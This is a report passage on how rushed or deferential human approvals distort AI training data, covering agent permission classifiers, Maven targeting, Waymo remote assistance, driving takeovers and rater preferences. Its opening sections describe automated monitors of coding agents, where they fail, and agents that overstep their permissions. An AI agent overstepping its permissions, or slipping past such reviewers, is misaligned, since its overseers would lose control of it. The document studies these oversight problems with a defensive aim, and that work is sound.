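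The general models behind the classifier may have been trained on users' sessions. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, the company trains new models on coding sessions from consumer accounts whose owners allow it, and on those of commercial customers only if they opt in. It may also use conversations flagged for safety review to train models for its safeguards team, according to *Is my data used for model training?* Neither policy specifies whether the training data includes answers to permission prompts, so it isn't publicly known whether those answers have indirectly influenced the classifier.

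Approvals can also mislead the classifier even when they aren't used as training data, because its input includes the user's messages from the session. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly inferred the user's consent, for example from their approval of a similar action earlier. Anthropic's current documentation sets a stricter standard. To clear a blocked action, the user has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, and the approval normally covers that action only once.

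OpenAI used approvals to evaluate the automated reviewer for its coding agent, Codex. To test whether the reviewer would obstruct users, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, measured how often it accepted requests that users had approved, and found that it accepted 99.1%. They name reviewer fatigue as one reason people approve commands they don't fully understand, so some of those approvals were probably mistakes, and an automated reviewer that caught them would score slightly worse on this test. To test safety, they used artificial cases with known answers, and the reviewer stopped 90.3% of those in which the agent had overstepped.

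Automated review will also change which human answers developers can collect. In auto mode, Claude Code goes back to asking the user after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Many of the remaining prompts will therefore be about actions the classifier has already judged risky. People may read these prompts more carefully because they are rare, or approve them quickly to get a stalled agent moving.

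## Military targeting and machine recommendations judged in seconds

Military crews also act on what software shows them, sometimes with less than a minute to decide and with lives at stake whatever they choose. The best-documented mistake occurred in 1988, when a US warship shot down an airliner. The ship's computer had recorded the aircraft's flight correctly, but the crew reported something else, which shows that operators under pressure don't always follow the machine.

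### The Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighter jets also used, and headed towards the ship. The captain decided to fire seven minutes and five seconds after the ship's radar first detected the aircraft. The ship's two missiles killed about 290 people.

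The ship's combat system, Aegis, kept a second-by-second record. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compares that record with the crew's account. The last column below comes from a report the ship sent more than nine hours after the shooting.

| | Recorded by Aegis | Reported by the ship |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, 13,500 feet when hit | 7,800 feet and descending |
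| Speed | 383 knots | 445 knots |
| Identification signal | A type that any aircraft can send | A code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |

The false identification began with a device that reads the signals aircraft send to identify themselves. An operator selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, but the device kept reading signals from the area around the airport for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. It probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, a sailor then checked the published flight schedule but did not find the flight, partly because the room was dark, the two airports were in different time zones and the flight was late. One officer suggested the aircraft might be commercial, but nobody else questioned the identification.

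The altitude error is harder to explain. In the last minute, the crew member who relayed information about aircraft repeatedly announced that the plane was descending, and was eventually shouting. That person's own screen would have shown it climbing. The screen of the officer who advised the captain on air threats would have shown the same, but the officer passed the warning on without looking. The captain's large displays couldn't show altitude.

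The investigators consulted a psychiatrist and a physiologist, who suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are convinced that a fighter is attacking unconsciously distort new data to fit that belief. The crew had reasons to expect an attack, including warnings about the holiday weekend and recent F-14 flights from the same airport. The investigators also offered a simpler explanation. The crew member may have read out the aircraft's distance, which was falling, and listeners may have mistaken it for altitude.

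Psychologists have still not settled the matter. In *Cognitive Performance Under Stress*, Yates, Klatzky and Young cite Christopher Wickens's suggestion that stress may have contributed, but call it a conjecture. They add that laboratory stress is, for ethical reasons, far milder than real-life stress, so nobody knows whether the effects seen in the laboratory carry over to a crew that thinks it is about to die.

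Senior officers also disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. The general in charge of US forces in the region thought the final report of a descent might have been decisive. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff doubted it, because the captain had less than a minute left and the aircraft was still approaching without answering warnings. The investigating admiral wrote that the captain might not have fired if Aegis had been his only source of information.

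If developers had trained a system on the crew's verdicts, this flight would have gone into the data as a descending fighter. Asking more people in the same room would not have corrected the error. Three others on watch agreed that the aircraft was descending, perhaps because they had heard the announcements. The ship's report still contained the error nine hours later. Investigators found it because they had the Aegis recordings, which did not depend on anyone's memory.

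### Maven and the school in Minab

Aegis displayed what its sensors detected and left the crew to identify the aircraft. Newer systems propose targets. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the main US one, built by the software company Palantir. Its vision models search satellite images and drone video and draw a yellow box around anything that looks like a target. An analyst checks the label. The software then ranks the aircraft or weapons that could strike the target, and the user can order the strike from the same screen.

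The United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. According to CSIS, that was ten times what was possible before. In earlier exercises, a targeting team of about 20 people using Maven had matched the performance of a team of more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

A thousand targets a day averages one every 86 seconds, but that isn't how long each decision took, because many teams work in parallel and officials had been developing possible targets in Iran for years. According to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI*, officials also added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the attack, which left reviewers with far more material to check.

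On the first day, missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, and about 120 of the dead were children. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Air Force Times reports that the building had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall separated the two sometime between 2013 and 2016. By 2026 the school had its own website.

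The United States has not officially accepted responsibility, although news organisations have gathered strong evidence that it carried out the strike. President Trump said of the attack, "I don't think it was us," according to a July report by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The head of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, has said its forces used AI tools to help pick targets and that humans approved the strike, according to Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*.

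Accounts conflict on the AI's part in the strike. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and that human error probably had. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* also blamed people. Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the site. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a partisan newsletter, summarises Bloomberg as reporting that officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review blamed old intelligence and satellite images, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI. By late October the Pentagon had not published that review. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) offers only a retired general's belief that a person made the final decision.

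Over-reliance is a plausible explanation, but bad data could have misled a careful reviewer too. Semafor notes that people working from outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military, unless they compared new satellite photos with old ones. An analyst had noticed changes there years earlier. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Los Angeles Times report that the analyst's note went unseen because the military's computer systems were not connected.

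The two explanations have different remedies. If reviewers approved the target because they were rushed, giving them more time should produce better decisions and better labels. If their images were ten years old, even eleven unhurried reviewers would probably have approved it too. In that case, a developer would need to know which images the reviewers saw as well as how long they looked.

### Drone operators with four seconds

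Experimenters can separate the effects of haste from those of bad data by giving everyone the same information and changing only the deadline. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) did this with 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels. Participants played drone operators and had either 15 or 4 seconds to choose whether to attack a group of enemies. On some trials, an AI system gave them a recommendation before they chose.

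Salatino and colleagues expected participants to rely more on the AI when they were hurried, but the results can't show whether they did. Participants attacked in 96% of the scenarios where an attack was clearly justified, 2% of those where it was clearly wrong, and 60% of the moral dilemmas, in which an attack would endanger civilians but holding back could endanger allied troops. The researchers report no influence on these rates other than the type of scenario. They also don't report how often participants followed the AI's advice or how often that advice was wrong.

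The attack rate can stay the same even when people defer to the AI much more. Suppose the AI recommends attacking in 60% of the dilemmas. Participants who ignored the AI and attacked in 60% of the dilemmas would have the same attack rate as participants who obeyed it every time.

Participants in the experiment did feel less responsible for their choices when they had AI advice or less time. On a scale from −100 to 100, their average rating was 75 without AI advice and 69 with it. It was 73 with 15 seconds to choose and 71 with 4 seconds, and in the dilemmas the shorter deadline lowered it from 74 to 70. Salatino and colleagues take the effect of the deadline as support for the idea that time pressure can lead to over-reliance. But people may feel less responsible for a hurried choice because they had no time to think about it, whether or not they followed the machine.

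Two earlier experiments they summarise come closer to measuring reliance. Tatasciore and Loft (2024) had people assign unmanned vehicles to missions with automated advice. Participants noticed fewer errors in the advice with 12 seconds than with 25. Rieger and Manzey (2022) had people search X-rays of luggage in 4.5 or 9 seconds. Participants accepted many wrong recommendations, but time pressure also hurt performance without advice.

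### When pressure increases reliance, and when it reduces it

The clearest evidence that haste increases over-reliance comes from logic puzzles. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) asked people recruited online to choose medicines for imaginary sick aliens. Each puzzle listed the alien's symptoms and the rules for treating them. An AI system recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a weaker but acceptable one 20% of the time and a wrong one the other 20%.

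The main experiment had 316 participants. Some worked without a timer, while others saw a 60-second countdown on each puzzle that turned red at zero, though they could keep working. Some saw the AI's advice with the puzzle, some saw it only after giving their own answer, and some got a random mix of these two arrangements and no advice. The table shows how often participants' final answers matched the AI's advice when that advice was wrong or second-best.

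| When the advice appeared | No time pressure | Time pressure |
|---|---|---|
| With the puzzle | 41% | 59% |
| After the person's first answer | 36% | 44% |
| Mixed | 50% | 44% |

The rise from 41% to 59% is statistically significant, while the other two changes could easily be due to chance. Among people who saw the advice first, overall accuracy fell only from 77% to 74%, and time per puzzle fell from 76 seconds to 41. A manager could reasonably accept that trade, but it is a bad one for a developer collecting labels, because human corrections are most valuable when the AI is wrong.

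People can match the AI's answer without deferring to it, because they make more mistakes of their own when hurried, and some of those will coincide with the machine's. Among participants who saw no advice, accuracy fell from 66% to 51% under time pressure.

An earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues alternated five-minute blocks with and without time pressure for the same 159 people. It found no significant effect of time pressure on over-reliance, apparently because people who had worked against the clock stayed fast after it was removed. Labels that operators give in quiet periods may therefore still reflect habits formed under time pressure, so keeping only those labels might not remove the problem.

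Time pressure can also make people use advice less. Swaroop and colleagues cite experiments by Cao and colleagues in which people gave an answer, saw the AI's advice and then could change their answer. Shortening the time for that last step usually reduced reliance on the AI. Both results could arise if hurried people choose whatever takes the least further work, which is the machine's answer if it comes first and their own if they have already given one.

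Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, found a pattern that only partly fits the least-work explanation. Their 302 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, saw an AI's opinion and then confirmed or changed their answers. The AI was right on half the reviews. In one condition, participants earned a bonus for a correct answer only if they gave it within 30 seconds. When the AI also explained its opinion, people in a hurry were less likely to let good advice correct their mistakes, as that explanation predicts. But they were also less likely to stand by a correct answer when the AI was wrong, which the least-work explanation doesn't predict. The time limit seems to have made them worse at telling good advice from bad, more than it changed how readily they followed the AI.

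Threatening to deduct money for wrong answers had mixed effects. In some conditions, people became a few percentage points less likely to resist bad advice, although Haduong and Smith had expected the threat to make them use advice more carefully. These findings are tentative because pressure did not reliably predict either kind of reliance in the researchers' statistical models. It did predict accuracy, which was lower under time pressure.

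Stress without a deadline had little effect on reliance on AI in a military sample. In *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation*, McGuire and Bernkopf (2023) tested 80 participants, nearly all on active military duty, and put half of them through the mock interview that the Melbourne researchers used. Everyone then predicted the next number in a sequence with help from two AI partners, one right 90% of the time and the other 60%. When participants disagreed with a partner, stress made no overall difference to how often they switched to its answer.

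In one subgroup, men who didn't know that correct answers earned money, stressed participants relied less on the accurate partner than calm ones did. That difference may be due to chance, since there were so many subgroups to compare. McGuire and Bernkopf also found that stressed participants said they trusted both partners more, even though they didn't follow them more often. Asking operators how much they trust a system is therefore a poor way to measure how much their labels depend on it.

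In the same experiment, people took longer to reject a partner's answer than to accept it, which may help explain why deadlines matter more than stress. If disagreeing with a machine also takes longer, a short deadline will prevent more disagreements than agreements, and the agreement rate in the log will be higher than the share of recommendations operators thought were right.

Maven's yellow box appears before the analyst has made a judgment, so it resembles the condition in which haste increased over-reliance most. Trained analysts may well behave differently from people solving puzzles at home. But if they behave similarly, asking for their judgment before showing the box would probably help them catch more of the machine's errors, and their first answers would give developers labels that the machine had not influenced.

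### Agreement that repeats the machine's answer

A label is useful for training because it adds information the model lacks. When an operator approves a recommendation without checking it, the label adds none, because it only repeats the model's output and is recorded as a human judgment. Training on that label makes the model more confident in the output, whether it was right or wrong.

Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 400 are flawed, the same share as in the alien puzzles. Suppose also that operators accept all 600 sound ones, and accept flawed ones at the rates Swaroop and colleagues measured when advice came first.

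| | Unhurried operators | Hurried operators |
|---|---|---|
| Sound recommendations accepted | 600 | 600 |
| Flawed recommendations accepted | 164 | 236 |
| Flawed recommendations rejected | 236 | 164 |
| System's accuracy according to the log | 76.4% | 83.6% |

The system's real accuracy is 60% in both columns, but haste raises its apparent accuracy by about seven points. Anyone who took that increase as evidence of progress would also have a reason to give operators less time.

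The effect on training could be larger than that figure suggests. If every flawed recommendation has the same chance of acceptance, unhurried operators reject each one more often than not, while hurried operators usually accept it. A model trained to predict the usual response would therefore learn to predict rejection from the first group's feedback and acceptance from the second's. Majority voting also widens the gap between the groups. A majority of eleven independent operators would approve a flawed recommendation 27% of the time if unhurried and 73% if hurried.

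Real operators differ from one another, so the change would be less abrupt. Swaroop and colleagues could predict from the first half of a session who would over-rely on the AI in the second. A developer who identified these operators could give their agreement with the AI less weight.

Hiring more skilled operators doesn't help much if they don't look. Suppose an operator approves a share w of recommendations unread, and catches a flaw with probability q when reading one. The chance that a flawed recommendation gets approved is

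w + (1 − w)(1 − q).

An expert who reads every recommendation and catches 80% of the flawed ones approves the other 20%. If the same expert reads only half of the recommendations and approves the rest unread, the share of flawed recommendations approved rises to 60%, and five out of six of those approvals just copy the machine's answer. Even an expert who caught every flaw in the half they read would still approve 50% of the flawed recommendations.

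Rejections of a machine's recommendations are more informative than approvals, because the operator isn't just repeating what the machine suggested, but they can still be wrong. The crew of the USS Vincennes contradicted accurate data, and a model that gave extra weight to every human disagreement would have learned more strongly from their mistake.

### Whether targeting systems learn from approvals

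Self-confirming labels are a danger in military targeting only if developers train on operators' decisions, and public documents don't settle whether they do. CSIS describes analysts reviewing and validating the labels that Maven's vision models produce. These checks could easily supply training data, but CSIS doesn't say what happens to them afterwards.

Military records may not show which strikes involved AI. In 2024 Central Command's chief technology officer said that computer vision had helped to identify targets for air strikes in the region, according to Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties. But when asked about strikes in Iraq that February, Central Command said it "did not know" whether AI had been involved, Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’* reports. Without such records, developers would have trouble separating approvals of the machine's proposals from approvals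 of targets that people found themselves, which they would need to do to estimate how many labels merely repeat the machine's output.

The aftermath of a strike is also a poor guide to whether the approval was right. Maven's users can see on drone and satellite feeds that a building has collapsed, which confirms that the weapon worked but not that the building was a military one. A mistaken approval could therefore stay in the data as a success, just as a missed intrusion can stay in a security centre's log as a harmless alert.

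Since the Minab strike, Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). The protection this gives will depend on what the checking system learns from. A system trained on past approvals would tend to approve the same kinds of target, whereas one that compared this year's satellite images with older ones could have detected the new wall at Minab even if every previous reviewer had missed it.

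## Self-driving vehicles: takeovers and remote answers

People correct self-driving vehicles in two main ways. In a car that needs supervision, the driver can brake or take the wheel, and the log records this takeover as several seconds of driving. A driverless car may have nobody inside to take over, so when its software has low confidence, it can send a question to a remote assistant, a person who may be in another state. The log then records the assistant's answer, which can be a single word.

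### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required approaching drivers to stop. An empty Jaguar operated by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, came from the opposite direction and stopped. According to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the car then passed the bus while students were boarding.

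The car's software sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance, and an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. There was no crash. Six vehicles passed the bus, four of them before the agent answered, so a model that copied the traffic around it would have made the same mistake.

It isn't clear why the agent got the answer wrong. The NTSB's account omits how long the agent took, what the screen showed, how many other cars needed help and how long the agent had been working. School Bus Fleet's headline, *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), is premature because the NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. The agent may have been hurried or tired, but a poor image or a misread question would explain the answer equally well.

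The question also combines two judgments. An agent could answer "No" because the vehicle didn't look like a school bus or because its lights didn't seem to be flashing, and the log would be the same either way. Asking two separate questions would show which judgment was wrong.

The NTSB's account doesn't cover whether Waymo trains its software on such answers. If it does, this label would teach the software that a bus with flashing lights and extended arms has no active signals. The mistake is easier to find than a security analyst's wrong verdict, which may stay hidden for months, because the bus carried cameras that film vehicles passing its stop arms. With that footage, a reviewer could correct the label in seconds.

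A wrong "yes" only makes the car wait until the bus leaves, but a wrong "no" sends it past children. In the Melbourne packing experiment, people who were both stressed and out of time leaned towards "no". If remote assistants under pressure do the same, the wording of this question means their bias favours the more dangerous mistake. An operator could require a second agent to confirm every "no". If each agent wrongly answered "no" 2% of the time and their errors were independent, both would do so 0.04% of the time. The benefit would be much smaller if both were looking at the same bad image.

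### The recall and the new query

Waymo had already recalled its software because its cars were passing stopped school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, attributes the fault to an August 2025 release that changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. Cars that had correctly stopped for a bus sometimes drove on because the software calculated that they were in the bus's way. Waymo finished installing a fix on 17 November 2025, eight weeks before the Austin incident.

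In November 2026 the regulator opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the fix was adequate. Most of the violations the regulator had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports the company's statement that it has received no further citations since March. Opening a query doesn't mean that the regulator has found Waymo at fault, and the causes of the later violations are still unknown.

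Those causes matter for training as well as for the law. A car can illegally pass a school bus because its software misjudged the situation or because a person gave it a wrong answer, and a bystander can't tell which. In the January case, the car had stopped and requested help, so a developer who labelled that drive as a planning error would be correcting the wrong part of the system. People outside the companies don't know how often remote answers contribute to such violations. When Senator Markey's office asked self-driving companies, including Waymo and Tesla, how often their remote staff intervene, all of them refused to disclose it.

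### What a takeover log contains

*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) presents 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on ordinary roads. The cars had driver assistance, which controls speed and steering while the driver watches the road. Each clip covers the ten seconds before and after the assistance switched off, with video of the road, the car's motion, the driver's use of the pedals and wheel, and the system's plans. The clips don't measure how alert the driver was.

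A takeover begins with the system driving, followed by a delay while the driver notices a problem and decides to act, and then the correction. The log doesn't show when the driver noticed the problem, so it can't be used to measure the delay. Using the time when the assistance switched off doesn't solve this, because in 65.6% of takeovers with braking or steering the driver had already begun to act by then, though usually only a fraction of a second earlier. Delays also vary widely. Wang and Zhou cite experiments in which drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over when the car prompted them to in non-urgent situations.

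Danger often peaks after the human takes control. Wang and Zhou examined 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of them, time to collision (the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the closing speed) fell lower in the next five seconds than it had in the previous five. The gap keeps shrinking while the brakes slow the car. If a developer blamed whichever of the driver or the system was in control when time to collision was lowest, the driver would often be blamed for a situation the system had created.

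### Why copying a takeover teaches late reactions

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) towards a lorry that has stopped 60 metres ahead, and the system doesn't slow it down. The driver waits two seconds for the system to react, then brakes with 30 metres left. Stopping from speed v within distance d takes a deceleration of v²/2d, so the driver needs 3.75 m/s², twice the deceleration needed from 60 metres. The car stops four seconds later, just before it reaches the lorry.

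*Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies a driving model that plans the next six seconds and makes a new plan ten times a second. To train such a model by copying, a developer treats the six seconds of recorded driving after each moment in the log as the right answer. When the lorry is 60 metres away, the supposed right answer is two seconds at full speed and then four seconds of hard braking.

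The label is supposed to be a human correction, but the car carries out only the start of each plan before it makes another, and the start of this one is the system's own mistake. A model that copied the log perfectly would begin to brake at 30 metres, as late as the driver did. That is still better than hitting the lorry, so copying can improve a bad system, but it can't teach the system to react sooner than the driver.

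Unnecessary takeovers do a different kind of harm. If a nervous driver steers back during a safe lane change, a model trained to copy the driver's logged actions learns to abandon safe lane changes.

### Moving the correction earlier

Ren and colleagues revise the log before training on it. Their data come from production cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai, where drivers or safety testers took over when they thought it necessary. After removing faulty recordings, they had 11,162 takeovers. About 36% concerned navigation (such as a car failing to make a turn), 34% lane changes and 22% obstacles.

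The first step is to create alternatives to the recorded path. Five of them move the driver's correction earlier, by 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5 seconds. If p(s) is the car's recorded position s seconds from now, the path moved earlier by Δ is

p(s + Δ) − p(Δ).

The car starts from where it is now and does immediately what it really did Δ seconds later.

In the lorry example, a two-second shift makes the car brake at once and as hard as the driver did, so it stops 30 metres short of the lorry. A one-second shift leaves 15 metres. Shifting can also make a path dangerous, because a turn that begins too early may cross the kerb. In two of the four cases that Ren and colleagues illustrate, some shifted paths left the drivable area. They discard a shifted path if its starting speed differs from the car's by more than 5 m/s, or its heading by more than 30 degrees. For example, one second before the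 driver brakes for the lorry, the 2.5-second shift would start at 9.4 m/s while the car is travelling at 15 m/s, so they would discard it.

The other alternatives come from the driving model, which proposes 32 paths at each moment. Ren and colleagues add three randomly stretched or squeezed versions of each, making 128 in all. If the takeover was unnecessary, one of these may be close to the path the car should have continued on.

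A second model, the scorer, then rates every path. It learns partly by picking the alternative closest to the path the car really took. This lesson has full weight for ordinary driving and for the human's driving after a takeover, but only a tenth of that weight in the six seconds before one. In those six seconds the scorer also receives a penalty for rating the recorded path highly:

penalty = ln(1 + e^(r − a)),

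where r is the recorded path's score and a is a kind of average of the alternatives' scores. The penalty is about 2.1 if the recorded path scores two points above the alternatives and 0.1 if it scores two points below. It favours no particular alternative, because the car never drove any of them and nobody knows how they would have turned out.

Finally, the highest-scoring alternative replaces the recorded path as the training target, but only in the six seconds before a takeover and only if it scores more than 0.1 points higher. This happened at about 34% of the moments sampled from that period. The driving model then trains on the revised log.

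### How well the revised logs work

Ren and colleagues tested the method on scenes rebuilt in a simulator from takeover logs they had not used for training. A run succeeded if the car produced valid plans and hit no vehicle, obstacle or kerb. The table gives success rates for all 587 valid scenes and for two of the five types.

| How the model was trained further | All scenes | Another car cuts in | Unprotected left turn |
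|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 70.9% | 86.9% | 42.6% |
| Copying the recorded driving | 75.3% | 84.9% | 63.8% |
| Copying the best of its own original plans | 73.4% | 84.9% | 57.4% |
| Adjusting recorded paths to fit preset costs | 71.9% | 81.6% | 42.6% |
| Choosing paths by fixed rules | 75.1% | 86.1% | 59.6% |
| Training directly for high scores from the scorer | 77.3% | 88.2% | 70.2% |
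| Replacing selected targets (Ren and colleagues) | 81.6% | 92.7% | 72.3% |

Training the car to copy the log got it through 26 more scenes than before, and training on the revised log got it through another 37. In scenes where another car cut in, copying did slightly worse than no training. Late reactions would likely hurt most there, but the difference is only about five scenes and could be chance.

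Training directly for high scores worked less well than using the scorer to choose targets. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model drifted towards paths unlike those the scorer had learned to judge, a known danger of training against a reward model.

Moving corrections earlier did not help without the randomly varied versions of the model's own plans: success was only 73.2%, no better than copying the log. With those versions, success was 75.3% with only a half-second shift, 75.9% with shifts of up to 1.5 seconds, and 81.5% with shifts of up to 2.5 seconds. Replacing a target whenever any alternative scored higher, during all of the system's driving, gave 79.4%, so a cautious rule seems slightly better than an eager one. These comparisons are rough because Ren and colleagues report one figure for each setup, with no measure of how much it would change if they trained again.

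The simulated traffic also followed its recorded movements whatever the car did, and nobody has reported a road test. On expert driving without takeovers, the path the scorer selected was on average 1.56 metres from the expert's, while the best available path was 0.33 metres away. Nobody checked directly whether the replacement paths before takeovers were better than the recorded ones, so the evidence that they were is the model's performance in the simulator.

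### The quality of the correction

The scorer treats the human's driving after a takeover as a good example and gives it full weight. But people often drive badly in the first seconds after taking control. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models those seconds with three human limits. Drivers misjudge distances, take time to act on their decisions, and react especially strongly to objects that are rapidly getting closer. In a study of 41 people that combined a real vehicle with simulated traffic, the model predicted hazardous takeovers earlier when it updated its estimates of these limits from each driver's actions.

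These limits affect training data differently. In Sun and colleagues' model, errors about distance are random, but the delay is systematic because it always makes the action late. Moving corrections earlier can therefore help with the delay, while collecting more takeovers would not. The strong reaction to approaching objects is also systematic, but moving corrections earlier does not remove it, so if a driver braked too hard in alarm, the revised log still shows them braking too hard, two seconds sooner.

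### When an expert should step in

Researchers who use a simulated expert can choose the moment of takeover, so they don't have to correct for late reactions. In *RoG-DAgger*, Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026) let a learning model drive in the CARLA simulator while an expert program was ready to take control. The expert program had the exact positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, while the learner had only a camera.

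They argue that a takeover can come too early as well as too late. If the expert steps in at the first sign of risk, the learner never faces the difficult situations it needs to learn from. If the expert waits too long, no correction can prevent the crash. Their rule starts when the expert predicts a collision and calls for emergency braking. The software works out whether braking along the planned path would be enough to avoid the collision. If so, the learner keeps control. Otherwise, the software looks for a path and speed that would avoid it, and the expert takes over if the software finds one. If it finds none and a crash is imminent, the car brakes.

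Training on these takeovers and on corrected plans for the seconds before failures raised the learner's success rate on a standard set of simulated routes from 67.3% to 73.3%. Removing the takeovers that followed the timing rule lowered the success rate by 7.7 points, more than removing any other component. A comparison method with earlier triggers collected about three times as much data but reached only 67.4%.

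Developers can't apply this rule to human drivers, because nobody should ask a driver to wait until ordinary braking would fail. Logs from real roads will therefore always contain takeovers that came earlier than would be best for training. They will also contain late ones, because people, unlike a program, need time to react. Zhong and colleagues' results show that timing matters, but they can't show how well a model would learn from tired or startled people.

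Another of their precautions does apply to human drivers. They discard examples from before a collision if the learner's camera couldn't see the vehicle responsible. A human driver may also brake for something the car's sensors missed, and a model trained on that reaction would learn to brake for no visible reason.

### Reactive, precautionary and needless takeovers

Human drivers often take over when little time is left. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InterScenes*, recorded a car with driver assistance in Shanghai traffic, mostly at rush hour. The shortest time to collision in each episode had a median of 0.97 seconds in episodes with a takeover and 2.99 seconds in the others. Some of the difference may have arisen after the driver took control, because each episode continues for 12 seconds after the takeover.

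But some takeovers came while the margins were still large. In one, the safety driver explained in an interview that they had expected the situation to get worse. Tian and colleagues call such takeovers anticipatory and don't report how common they are. The table shows how a developer could treat these and the other kinds of takeover.

| Kind of takeover | Situation | Use in training |
|---|---|---|
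| Reactive | The margin is already small | Treat the system's driving as wrong and move the correction earlier |
| Precautionary | The margin is large, but the driver has reason to expect trouble | Keep the correction's timing, and treat it as weak evidence that the system was wrong |
| Needless | The system would have coped well | Keep the system's own plan as the target |
| Planned | The driver wants to turn, change lanes or stop at a red light | Leave it out unless the system should have done this itself |

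Planned takeovers are the easiest to remove. Wang and Zhou excluded them, along with unclear cases, by applying automatic rules and then watching the videos. This left 6,206 of their 16,446 takeovers.

Precautionary and needless takeovers are much harder to tell apart. Both happen while the margins are large, and because of selective labels, the data again don't show what the system would have done. Moving a precautionary correction 2.5 seconds earlier could also make the model overly cautious, since the driver had already acted early enough.

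A simulator can supply some of the missing evidence. In Ren and colleagues' test, the model with no further training avoided a collision in 71% of the scenes, all taken from takeover logs. The takeovers in those scenes may still have been needed, because a car can avoid a collision and still miss its turn or frighten a cyclist. The other vehicles in the simulation also repeated movements they may have made in response to the human driver. But simulating the system's own plan in each scene would at least identify takeovers that clearly prevented a crash.

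Another check compares the system with an ordinary human driver. Wang and Zhou fitted a simple model of braking to what people did after 822 takeovers, then used it to estimate how a person would have driven in the second before a takeover. They measured urgency as closing speed divided by distance. For every 0.01 per second by which urgency under the system exceeded the estimate for a human driver, the odds of a takeover in the next quarter of a second rose by about 20%. The measure improved predictions only slightly, so drivers must have had many other reasons for taking over.

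Developers should also watch the video before they call a takeover needless. Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 safety-critical cases, and in 97 of them the car's signals seemed to miss a plainly visible vehicle ahead, misplace it or register it late. The driver would seem to have braked for no reason if developers checked only the signals.

Cases where a driver should have taken over but didn't are even harder to find, because the log contains no takeover. Ren and colleagues' scorer learns from uninterrupted driving at full weight, which treats the lack of a takeover as approval. If a driver was inattentive or relied too much on the system, the system's mistakes enter the training data as good driving. A developer could also apply Wang and Zhou's braking model to drives without takeovers to find moments when the system approached another vehicle faster than a person would have.

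## Paid raters of language models and the conditions they work in

Paid raters read a language model's answers and judge which are better. Labeling is their job, whereas a driver who takes over from a self-driving car is trying to avoid an accident and produces a label only as a by-product. Nobody is in danger while the raters decide, but their judgments help shape the replies that hundreds of millions of people get, so even a small bias in them could matter.

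### From two answers to a reward

According to *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), OpenAI employs hundreds of contractors for this work. A contractor reads a real user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, and rates and critiques several answers from ChatGPT.

Developers can turn such ratings into pairs, each with a chosen and a rejected answer. A ranking of four answers gives six pairs. To fit a reward model, they give each answer a score r and add up a penalty for every pair:

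−ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

The penalty is large when the rejected answer has the higher score, and fitting adjusts the scores to minimize the total penalty. At the best fit, A's score minus B's equals the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of raters who chose A. If 60% chose A, the gap is about 0.41.

### Quotas, repetition and distressing material

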